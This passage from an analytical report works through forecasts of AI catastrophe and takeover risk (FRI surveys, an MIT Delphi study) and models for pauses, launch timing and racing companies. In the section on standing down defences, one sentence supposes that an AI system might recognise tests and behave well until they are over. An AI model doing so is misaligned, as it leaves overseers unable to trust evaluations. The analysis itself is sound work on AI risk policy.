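Another result in the later survey cannot be due to a difference in definitions, because the institute asked twice about world output reaching at least 115% of its highest level in any earlier year, once by 2070 and once by 2100. It called this "transformative AI" only in the 2070 question.

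| Group | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 78 superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| 58 experts from all fields | 16% | 10% |
| 23 AI experts | 15% | 5% |

Every group's median probability was lower for the later deadline. The group sizes are the same for both dates, so presumably the same people answered both questions. If so, at least one superforecaster and one AI expert must have contradicted themselves, though the medians alone do not prove that more than one in each group did. The label may have made some people think about advanced AI when answering the first question and about the history of economic growth when answering the second.

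Hadshar also found that some forecasters' probabilities contradicted the statements they agreed with. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it "will arise within the next 50 years," or by 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. Unless the two extra years matter a great deal, roughly one superforecaster in eight and one expert in four agreed with a statement while giving it less than a 50% chance of being true.

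### Overlapping catastrophes in the MIT Delphi study

In the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, conducted with researchers at MIT, experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. But *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* says in a footnote that the experts did not assess this joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

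The five risks that experts rated most severe had mean probabilities of 21.5%, 21.0%, 18.0%, 16.6% and 12.8%. These numbers alone allow a very wide range for the total probability.

| Relation between the five catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two ever happen together | 90% |
| They are independent | 63% |
| The others happen only if the likeliest one does | 21.5% |

The risks also overlap by definition. "Dangerous capabilities," at 21.5%, covers mass harm from abilities such as designing weapons, whether the cause is human misuse, harmful goals in the AI or a failure. "Weapons and cyberattacks," at 21.0%, covers deliberate use by humans. The study's example of an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong to both.

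The experts gave about a 17% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, 21.0% from weapons and 21.5% from dangerous capabilities. If dangerous capabilities included every catastrophe from the other two, the chance of both a weapons catastrophe and a misalignment catastrophe would have to be at least 21.0% + 17% − 21.5% = 16.5%. Nearly every future with a misalignment catastrophe would then also have one from weapons. More likely, the experts did not treat one category as containing the others. Each expert also rated only the areas they knew well, so the same people did not rate every risk, and the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

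These probabilities also assume "business as usual," meaning that nobody adds safety measures specific to AI. If governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts, the mean for dangerous capabilities drops from 21.5% to about 12%. If these two scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities, the overall probability would be about 17%. The study's abstract includes the business-as-usual condition, but its conclusion omits it when repeating the result for the 18 risks.

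The LEAP panel gave a lower probability than the Delphi study for what looks like a less severe event. LEAP's medians imply a 15.5% chance by 2031 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Delphi study's 21.5% is for a catastrophe, which requires more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. LEAP's event should be more likely, because its death threshold is much lower and it includes AI-driven events of any kind, while the Delphi figure covers only one of the study's 24 risks.

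Several differences could explain this without any incoherence:

- The Delphi study counts harms such as the collapse of democracy, which may kill nobody and have no price.
- Its experts may have added up losses from many small incidents, while LEAP asked about an event. The organisers raised the threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.
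- The 21.5% is a mean, while the 15.5% comes from medians. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean risk of extinction was three times the median.
- The 21.5% assumes business as usual, while LEAP's forecast allows for new safety measures.

The dates cannot explain the gap, since the Delphi study's five-year period ends in 2030, before LEAP's deadline. The panels also had different members, who may disagree. To find out how much of the gap is real, one panel would have to answer both questions under the same condition and give separate probabilities for deaths, financial losses and other harms.

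### When or whether

The two groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study disagreed with each other far more than these panels did. By the end of the project, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%. Existential catastrophe was defined as extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

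The two groups' medians differ by a factor of 167, but their closest members almost agreed. The least worried member of the concerned group gave 2.4%, and the most worried skeptic gave 2%. The mean was 23% for the concerned group and 0.46% for the skeptics, a ratio of 50.

Another inconsistency seems to be a reporting error. The report lists one skeptic's first forecast as 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, but the participant's own note gives it as one in ten million. Someone may have added a percent sign to the fraction 0.0000001. Correcting the figure wouldn't change the median, since both values are far below it, but it would raise the eleven skeptics' pooled probability by about 50% if their forecasts were combined by averaging log-odds.

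The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and average wellbeing below 4 out of 10. We calculated the hazards by treating each group's medians as one person's forecast.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics | Concerned, hazard per year | Skeptics, hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 0.56% | 0.10% |
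| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.002% | 0.035% |
| Never in the 1,000 years | 60% | 70% | | |
| Total | 99% | 109.6% | | |

For example, the skeptics' probability of no bad outcome so far drops from 92.4% in 2100 to 80.4% in 2200, so their hazard over that century is ln(0.924/0.804)/100 = 0.14% a year. The concerned group's hazard is more than five times the skeptics' before 2100, but about a third of the skeptics' in the following century.

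The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the thousand-year risk as 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, by subtracting the median for "never" from 100%. Adding the medians for the three periods instead gives 39% and 39.6%, so the groups would agree almost exactly. Neither method is wrong. The skeptics' medians, including the one for "never", add up to 109.6%, but this can happen even if each skeptic's answers add up to 100%. Three hypothetical forecasters with such answers can produce nearly the same medians.

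| Person | Before 2100 | 2100 to 2200 | 2200 to 3023 | Never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 2% | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| B | 1% | 12% | 25% | 62% | 100% |
| C | 8% | 12% | 5% | 75% | 100% |
| Median | 8% | 12% | 20% | 70% | 110% |

With either method, the groups disagree much more about when a catastrophe would happen than about whether one will. About 90% of the concerned group's thousand-year risk falls before 2100, compared with about 19% of the skeptics'. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics said this would never happen. Expectations about the arrival of powerful AI do not explain the difference, because the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance of it by 2100 and the median skeptic gave 90%.

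But the agreement covers a mixture of outcomes, and the groups may have had different ones in mind. By 2100, the medians for the three kinds of extinction (through misuse, through the AI's own intent and by accident) sum to 15.5% for the concerned group and 0.06% for the skeptics. The medians for bad outcomes that humanity survives sum to 8% and 7.5%. These sums are rough, since the concerned group's total is 23.5% but its median for all the bad outcomes together was 35%. Even so, the groups already gave similar probabilities for disasters short of extinction by 2100, while the concerned group's probability of extinction was more than two hundred times the skeptics'.

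The thousand-year question did not separate extinction from the other outcomes it covered. The skeptics' 20% for the years after 2200 could therefore be mostly extinction, which would mean they expect the same disaster later, or mostly misery under AI, which is a different disaster.

The skeptics' comments support both readings. One skeptic, James, disagreed about timing. He said that his view of existential risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because AI would need time to become superintelligent, then misaligned, and then to kill everyone. Others thought that few AI systems would ever have goals that call for killing everyone, or that AI would remain a tool. Those are reasons to expect that extinction will never happen, and a longer horizon does little to weaken them. To separate the two kinds of skeptic, the researchers would need each person's probability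 of extinction alone in each of the three periods.

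## What each representation changes for planning

Two forecasters both put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. One places 8 of the 10 percentage points between 2026 and 2036, and the other spreads all 10 evenly from 2026 to 2100. Suppose engineers are building a defence that will be ready in 2036 and will halve the risk from then on. Under the first forecast, 2 points remain after 2036, and the defence removes 1 of them. Under the second, 10 × 64/74 = 8.6 points remain, and the defence removes 4.3.

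The two forecasters can have reason to choose differently between a weaker defence that is ready sooner and a stronger one that is ready later. In the table, the early forecaster's 8 points are assumed to fall evenly over the ten years.

| Defence | Points saved if the danger comes early | Points saved if the danger is even |
|---|---|---|
| Ready in 2028, cuts later risk by a fifth | 0.20 × 8.4 = 1.7 | 0.20 × 9.7 = 1.9 |
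| Ready in 2036, halves later risk | 0.50 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.50 × 8.6 = 4.3 |

In a mixture cure model, a defence that is ready at time D and prevents a share q of later catastrophes reduces the probability of catastrophe by q × (1 − c) × S_u(D). Here c is the probability that a catastrophe never happens, and S_u(D) is the probability that it happens after D, given that it happens at all. The factor 1 − c is the same for every project, so it affects how much to spend in total but not which project to fund first. Two people who disagree about whether a catastrophe will ever happen can therefore agree on priorities, as long as they agree on when it would happen if it does.

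The concerned and skeptical groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study disagreed in the opposite way, giving similar total risks over a thousand years but very different timing. Based on their median forecasts, a project finished in 2100 that halved all later risk would reduce the total by about 2 percentage points for the concerned group and 16 for the skeptics. The skeptics, who see less risk this century, therefore have more reason to fund very slow projects.

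### Work now or work later

Work against a distant danger can easily go to waste, a problem Ord called nearsightedness in a 2014 essay on the timing of such work. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may then learn that another danger mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. But other work, such as choosing a direction, training people, raising money and recruiting, is more valuable the earlier it starts. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

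That advice depended on a forecast that most of the danger was 25 to 35 years away. Ord based this on a survey in which the median expert expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. Suppose an hour spent on recruitment produces four hours of direct work, but only after ten years. With the even forecast, those four hours are worth 4 × 0.86 = 3.5 hours of direct work today. With the early forecast, they are worth 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 hours, so direct work is better.

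Uncertainty about the date also favours early work. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and to work on risks that might come early. Ord explained in a postscript that if the danger comes soon, few people will have worked on it, so each extra hour matters more.

Suppose the danger is equally likely to arrive after 100 or 10,000 researcher-years, and an extra year of research is worth one divided by the total done before the danger arrives. An extra year now helps in both cases, so it is worth 0.5/100 + 0.5/10,000 = 0.00505. An extra year near the end of the longer period helps only in the longer case, so it is worth 0.5/10,000 = 0.00005. The early year is therefore worth about a hundred times as much, and would still be worth about ten times as much if nearsightedness wasted nine tenths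 of it.

### Catastrophe as an interest rate

Planners also have to decide how much a distant benefit is worth today. A reward with a 60% chance of being received is worth 60% of its full value, so a survival function can also serve as a discount function (Said 2018, *Hyperbolic discounting*). With a constant hazard h, a benefit t years away is worth exp(−ht) of its full value, so the hazard works exactly like an interest rate.

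The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used a rate of this kind. It discounted future people's welfare by only 0.1% a year, to allow for the possibility of extinction. This rate implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century (1 − exp(−0.1)).

The British government evaluates public projects using the discount rate r = δ + L + μg, where δ is impatience, L is the risk of a disaster that wipes out the benefits, and μg allows for future people being richer. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) gives this rate as 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, declining after that. A new forecast of AI catastrophe should change only L. Multiplying a benefit by the survival probability S(t) while leaving the same risk in L counts that risk twice.

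The hazard in L should also include only events that would destroy the benefit in question. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel made forecasts about the death of a tenth of humanity, which would leave the other nine tenths able to use a new railway or benefit from a stable climate.

If the planner is unsure of the hazard, the effective discount rate falls over time, for the same reason that a pooled hazard falls when forecasters disagree. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that the rate for the very distant future approaches the lowest rate the planner thinks possible. Said describes a 1998 version by Sozou, in which the unknown hazard h follows an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging exp(−ht) over that distribution gives a discount function of 1/(1 + kt).

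All three cases in the table start with a hazard of 1% a year. In the last case, the probability of never is 75%, and the hazard is 4% a year if a catastrophe is coming.

| Value today of a benefit worth 100 | In 10 years | In 100 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard known to be 1% | 90.5 | 36.8 | 0.005 |
| Hazard unknown, average 1% | 90.9 | 50.0 | 9.1 |
| Never share of 75% | 91.8 | 75.5 | 75.0 |

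The choice of representation hardly matters for a ten-year project, but it determines whether a thousand-year project has any value. With an unknown hazard, the value still approaches zero as the horizon lengthens, but much more slowly. With a never share, the value stays at or above 75, so an endless stream of equal yearly benefits has infinite value unless the planner discounts for some other reason, such as economic growth.

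A falling discount rate can make people abandon their own plans, but it need not do so if it falls because they are learning about an unknown hazard. Suppose their average estimate of the hazard is 10% a year. Someone offered $100 now or $105 in a year should take the $100, since $105/1.1 is only $95. Offered $100 in 20 years or $105 in 21, they should prefer to wait, since $105/3.1 = $33.9 and $100/3 = $33.3. If they still believe in a 10% hazard when year 20 comes, they will change their mind and take the $100. But 20 years without a catastrophe should have lowered their average estimate to 10%/3 = 3.3%, which makes the $105 worth $101.6, so they should still prefer to wait.

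### Saving for retirement

Many people who worry about AI ask whether they should still save for old age. A simple model divides adult life into two equal periods, with income only in the first. If a 10% rise in spending is worth the same at any spending level, and we ignore interest and other causes of death, the best share of income to save is S/(1 + S), where S is the probability of reaching the second period. The table applies this formula to figures from earlier in the report, with the second period starting in 35 years.

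| Belief about catastrophe | Chance of none in 35 years | Share of income to save |
|---|---|---|
| It will not happen | 100% | 50% |
| 25% chance that it ever happens, at 5% a year if so | 79% | 44% |
| 1.05% a year (10% per decade), without end | 69% | 41% |
| 50% within three years, then no danger | 50% | 33% |
| 50% in every three years, without end | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The last two rows assume the same risk over the next three years. A person who turns Paul Christiano's 50/50 estimate into a permanent hazard rate would stop saving altogether, while a person who expects the danger to pass would save two thirds as much as someone with no worries about AI catastrophe. Christiano did not say that the rate would continue, and his estimate was for AI takeover, which many people might survive.

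This model leaves out the possibility that advanced AI could also change what savings are worth, by making investors very rich or goods so cheap that savings hardly matter. Still, people who stop saving will be poor if they reach old age, so a small or moderate probability of never is enough to justify a pension.

### Risk this century and risk for all time

A claim that a project "cuts existential risk by one percentage point" can refer to the risk in one period or to the total risk over all time. David Thorstad has complained that people confuse the two, which makes risk reduction look far more valuable than it is.

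Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% in every century. A project that cuts it to 9% this century, and does nothing afterwards, adds about a tenth of a century to humanity's expected future. A project that cuts the total risk over the next million years from 100% to 99% adds at least 100 centuries, a thousand times as much, because it creates a 1% chance of surviving all 10,000 centuries. But to achieve this, the hazard would have to fall to −ln(0.01)/10,000 = 0.046% a century, less than one two-hundredth of its original level, and stay there for a million years.

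If the risk is r in every century, surviving the present century brings an average of 1/r centuries, including the present one. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.01/r centuries, which is a tenth of a century when r is 10%. Removing all of this century's risk is worth r × 1/r = 1 century, whatever r is. *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (Ord, 2014) presents a simple model in which the value of reducing the risk is likewise large but not overwhelming.

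*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and concludes that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. In the simple version, someone who expects a 50% risk in every century should value a one-percentage-point cut at 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 centuries, or two years. The value is low because a later catastrophe will probably soon end the future that the cut protects.

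The standard reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk is high now but will be low later. If that is true, surviving this century brings a much longer future.

| Risk in each later century | Value of a one-point cut this century |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 centuries |
| 1% | 1 century |
| 0.1% | 10 centuries |
| Zero | No limit |

The reply therefore works only for someone who can defend a low hazard in the distant future, and forecasts that end in 2100 don't help them do that. The three ways of extending the LEAP experts' forecast after 2100 fitted their medians equally well. If the hazard is constant after 2100, the risk is about 10% a century and a one-point cut is worth about ten years, but if there is no hazard after 2100, the value of the same cut has no limit.

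Some reasons to reduce the risk don't depend on the distant future. About 8 billion people are alive today, so cutting the risk of extinction in the next decade by one percentage point saves 80 million of them in expectation, a figure that Thorstad's argument doesn't change.

### What a month of delay is worth

A pause in AI development stops step hazard but not state hazard, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more danger than it adds. In his November 2026 paper on risk ceilings, Gan turns this into a formula. If a short pause starts now and development then resumes along the same path, each month of pause lowers the cumulative hazard by

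mA − w.

Here A is the remaining cumulative hazard, m is the fraction of A that a month of safety research removes, and w is the monthly state hazard of the systems already in use. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds hazard.

The never share determines A, because A = −ln(never share). The takeoff scenario that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project has a never share of 25%, so A = 1.386. With m = 0.086 and w = 0.002 at the start, pausing for a month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117. Keeping m the same, we calculated how dangerous existing systems could be before a pause would stop being worthwhile.

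| Never share | Hazard still ahead, A | Highest monthly state hazard at which a pause helps |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.386 | 11.9% |
| 75% | 0.288 | 2.5% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.9% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 0.4% |

An optimist can therefore support a pause while existing systems are nearly harmless. As capability rises, w grows and A shrinks. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the value of a pause turns negative just before month 16, when the current model is dangerous and little development remains for a pause to make safer. If the danger continued after the takeoff, A would be larger, and a late pause could still be worthwhile.

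Gan also asks whether a government could promise both a limit on monthly hazard and a delay of no more than a year, which is roughly how long a rival country would need to catch up. In the plan he studies most closely, a company stops improving its models for a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then resumes its original path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so work that once took half of it takes an eighth, and the rest goes to safety.

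With this plan, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The 8% assumes that safety research is 0.69 times as productive as in the main scenario. At the main scenario's productivity, the plan's risk is 2%. With that productivity and a shorter learning period of 7.5 months, the risk is 8% and customers lose 4.1% of the value.

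If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as in the main scenario, no plan can keep both promises. Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the monthly limit, so research would have to halve it almost six times to get below the limit. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety and research is as productive as in the main scenario. Keeping the monthly promise would still allow a high total risk, because the limit is 4.92% a month for the whole industry, and 30 months at that rate would add up to a 1 − exp(−0.0492 × 30) = 77% chance of catastrophe.

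Slower development can raise the risk. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power and gives safety research 25%. If the safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because the company spends longer at each dangerous level. Making companies do AI research with older models raises it by 16.8 points. A one-year pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company returns with more computing power and passes through the most dangerous levels faster. That result depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If a sudden jump is more dangerous than the same progress in small steps, the rapid progress after a pause could raise the risk instead.

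People who favour a pause disagree about when to have it, because they disagree about whether lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones. In Gan's main scenario, a pause works best at the start, because knowledge gained early makes every later model safer. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late, when AI systems are smart enough to help with alignment and governance. Gan tests this view by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff and that half of the early knowledge goes out of date. The best time to start a one-year pause then moves from the beginning to month 9, but waiting only lowers the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 27%.

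### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom starts from the fact that people also die while a launch is delayed. In his 2026 paper, he considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, they might live another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%. Bostrom does not call a 97% risk acceptable, and he spends the rest of the paper examining how long it is worth waiting for a safer launch.

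Suppose the launch risk is p today and falls at a rate r as safety research advances. People die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. With p = 20% and a risk that falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.90) = 0.105 and the wait is 0.67 years, or eight months. The Bostrom paper gives many other cases, including these.

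| Yearly fall in launch risk | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The recommended wait is longest when safety progress is moderately fast. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little, and if it is very fast, the safety work is soon done. The results also depend on how much people value distant years. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the recommendation is to launch now, but it changes to never launching if people discount future years at 3%.

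The best wait depends even more on whose survival we count. Bostrom set aside the question of how to minimise the risk to humanity as a whole, but his formula can give a rough answer. For humanity's survival, m₀ is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, instead of ordinary deaths, and we set m₁ to zero. With the Stern Review's extinction risk of 0.1% a year and a 20% launch risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is (1/0.105) × ln(0.2 × 0.106/0.001) = 29 years. The same launch risk forecast gives a wait of eight months when we count ordinary deaths. The risk at launch is 0.9% after the longer wait and 18.6% after the shorter one.

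In this version, the launch risk remaining at the best date is m₀/(m₀ + r), regardless of the starting risk. If launch risk falls by only 3% a year, the remaining risk is 0.001/0.0315 = 3.2%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors should accept more risk, so giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce the total risk.

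In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research can speed up once researchers have the actual system to study. The best policy in these models is usually to move quickly until such a system exists, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called it "abhorrent" to argue for acceleration in present circumstances. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, for instance by coming too early, moving development to secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban. He also warns that his results are not a policy recommendation.

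### Companies in a race

The analysis so far has assumed that one decision-maker sets the pace. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan considers three competing companies. Each would lose everything in a catastrophe but counts only its own third of the danger, and each is more likely to lead the market if it arrives early. A company therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the industry's cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. A common rule that served all three would accept the delay for a cut as small as 0.0025.

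| Who sets the pace | Length of the takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to the common rule's pace and the others respond | Not given | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no deadline | 69 months | 6% |

When one company slows down, its rivals cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, so its slowdown achieves only about a quarter of what the common rule would. The 69-month path nearly stops capability research, leaving it 0.06% of computing power. That is hard to imagine unless other countries slow down too, since a rival could catch up in about a year.

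The third row shows how much the risk depends on what companies do with the computing power they free. If they use only 5% of it for safety research, a year's delay leaves a 47% risk. In Gan's other paper, with the same hazards and safety productivity, a year's delay leaves a 2% risk if all the freed computing power goes to safety.

In late September 2026, the White House and six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, agreed on an Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord does not limit the speed of AI development, so the race continues in Gan's model. If audits led every company to put 25% of its computing power into safety, the risk in the model would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the companies did not respond by moving more of their remaining computing power into capability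 research. We cannot tell from the model how well the audits would work.

The never share affects these results less than one might expect. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8%. But if that risk is below about 12%, the model no longer accounts for companies racing as fast as Gan assumes.

### Which inputs are judgements

The precise outputs of these models can hide how little anyone has measured.

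| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at full speed | 75% | An example by the AI Futures Project |
| Risk with outside assessors | 40% | The same example |
| Effect of a month of safety research | Removes 8.3% of later hazard | Gan's fit to those two figures |
| State and step hazard | Half each | Gan's assumption |
| Growth in computing power | Doubles every six months | Past growth in training, extended forward |
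| Value of a one-year lead | Multiplies the odds of winning by 2.5 | Gan's fit to an assumed racing speed |
| Years of life left without superintelligence | 40 | Population statistics, rounded |
| Years of life left with it | 1,400 | Death rates of healthy young adults, if ageing ends |
| Yearly fall in launch risk | 0% to 99% | A range that Bostrom tries |

The AI Futures Project gave its two figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. The quantity in the third row matters most for a pause, and nobody has measured it. Gan obtained it by treating the fall from 75% to 40% as the effect of a one-year pause, although the AI Futures Project was describing a system of risk assessments. The formulas are still useful for identifying which of these numbers people need to argue about.

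### When to stand down

After enough quiet years, a planner may want to close an expensive defence. Suppose it is worth its cost only while the hazard is above 0.5% a year, and that the hazard is 10% a year if a catastrophe is coming. Each quiet year raises the never share and lowers the overall hazard, which reaches 0.5% after

t = (1/0.1) × ln[((1 − c)/c) × (0.1 − 0.005)/0.005] years,

where c is the never share at the start.

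| Never share at the start | Quiet years before standing down |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7.5 |
| 60% | 25 |
| 10% | 51 |
| Zero | Never |

Only years in which the danger was present count. The rule also assumes that the planner can restore the defence as quickly as they shut it down. Suppose rebuilding takes ten years and the hazard rises by 0.21 percentage points a year, as in an earlier example. After one year, the hazard is 0.2%, well below the limit. But a planner who stands down then would have no defence until year 11, when the hazard is 2.3%. The planner should therefore compare the cost with the danger over the whole rebuilding period.

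If the danger comes mainly from advances in capability, the planner should count advances instead of years. Ten safe advances are weak evidence, because they would have a 0.97^10 = 74% probability even if each carried a 3% risk. The planner would need to see about ln(20)/0.0305 = 98 safe advances for the evidence to favour "no risk" over "3% each" by a factor of 20. A new kind of system may also make the record from earlier systems irrelevant.

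Direct tests can justify standing down much sooner. In one of Bostrom's models, the planner thinks the launch risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its launch risk. Ignoring safety progress between tests, we calculate that one pass lowers the average risk to 20% and three passes lower it to 9%. Bostrom concludes that planners should choose a policy that responds to test results instead of fixing a date in advance. Real tests may be less informative, particularly if an AI system can recognise them and behave well until they are over.

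Finding out whether lasting safety has arrived can be just as useful. In the earlier example with a 5% hazard of catastrophe and a 10% hazard of lasting safety, a planner who knows that safety has not arrived still faces a 5% hazard after fifty years without a catastrophe, so those years alone are never a reason to end precautions. The planner can end them as soon as they confirm that safety has arrived.

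### Choices that do not depend on the never share

The four invented hazard functions from earlier in the report all give a 10% chance of catastrophe in the first ten years, but their probabilities of never range from zero to 85%. We compared a project that prevents half of the catastrophes in the first ten years with one that prevents half of those in the following forty.

| Shape of the hazard | Never share | Points saved in years 1–10 | Points saved in years 11–50 |
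|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0% | 5 | 15 |
| Rising | 0% | 5 | 41 |
| Temporary peak | 81% | 5 | 4.5 |
| Fading | 85% | 5 | 2.6 |

The early project saves 5 points by year 10 in every row, so a planner can fund it without settling what happens after 2100. The later project's value varies sixteenfold across the rows. But how long the early project's benefit lasts depends on the shape of the hazard. If the futures it saves then face the same hazard as other surviving futures, 4.7 of the 5 points remain at year 50 with the fading hazard, but only 0.4 with the rising one. With the rising hazard, the early project mostly delays catastrophe, and someone has to use the extra time to reduce the later danger.

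This favours defences that work soon and modest preparations that keep later choices open, such as developing ways to verify a pause before anyone has decided to pause. It counts against decisions that make sense only if the probability of never is close to 0 or 1, such as spending a pension early because catastrophe is certain or dismantling a defence because catastrophe is impossible.

It also favours research into how much safety research helps. When Gan lowered the full-speed risk from 75% to 25%, 10% and 5%, and the monthly limit in proportion, the safety productivity needed to keep both promises did not change, so optimists and pessimists would both want to know the actual productivity before deciding how long to pause. In his main scenario, evidence that raised the lowest plausible productivity from 0.69 to 1 would reduce the share of five-year services given up to keep those promises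 from 13% to 4.1%.
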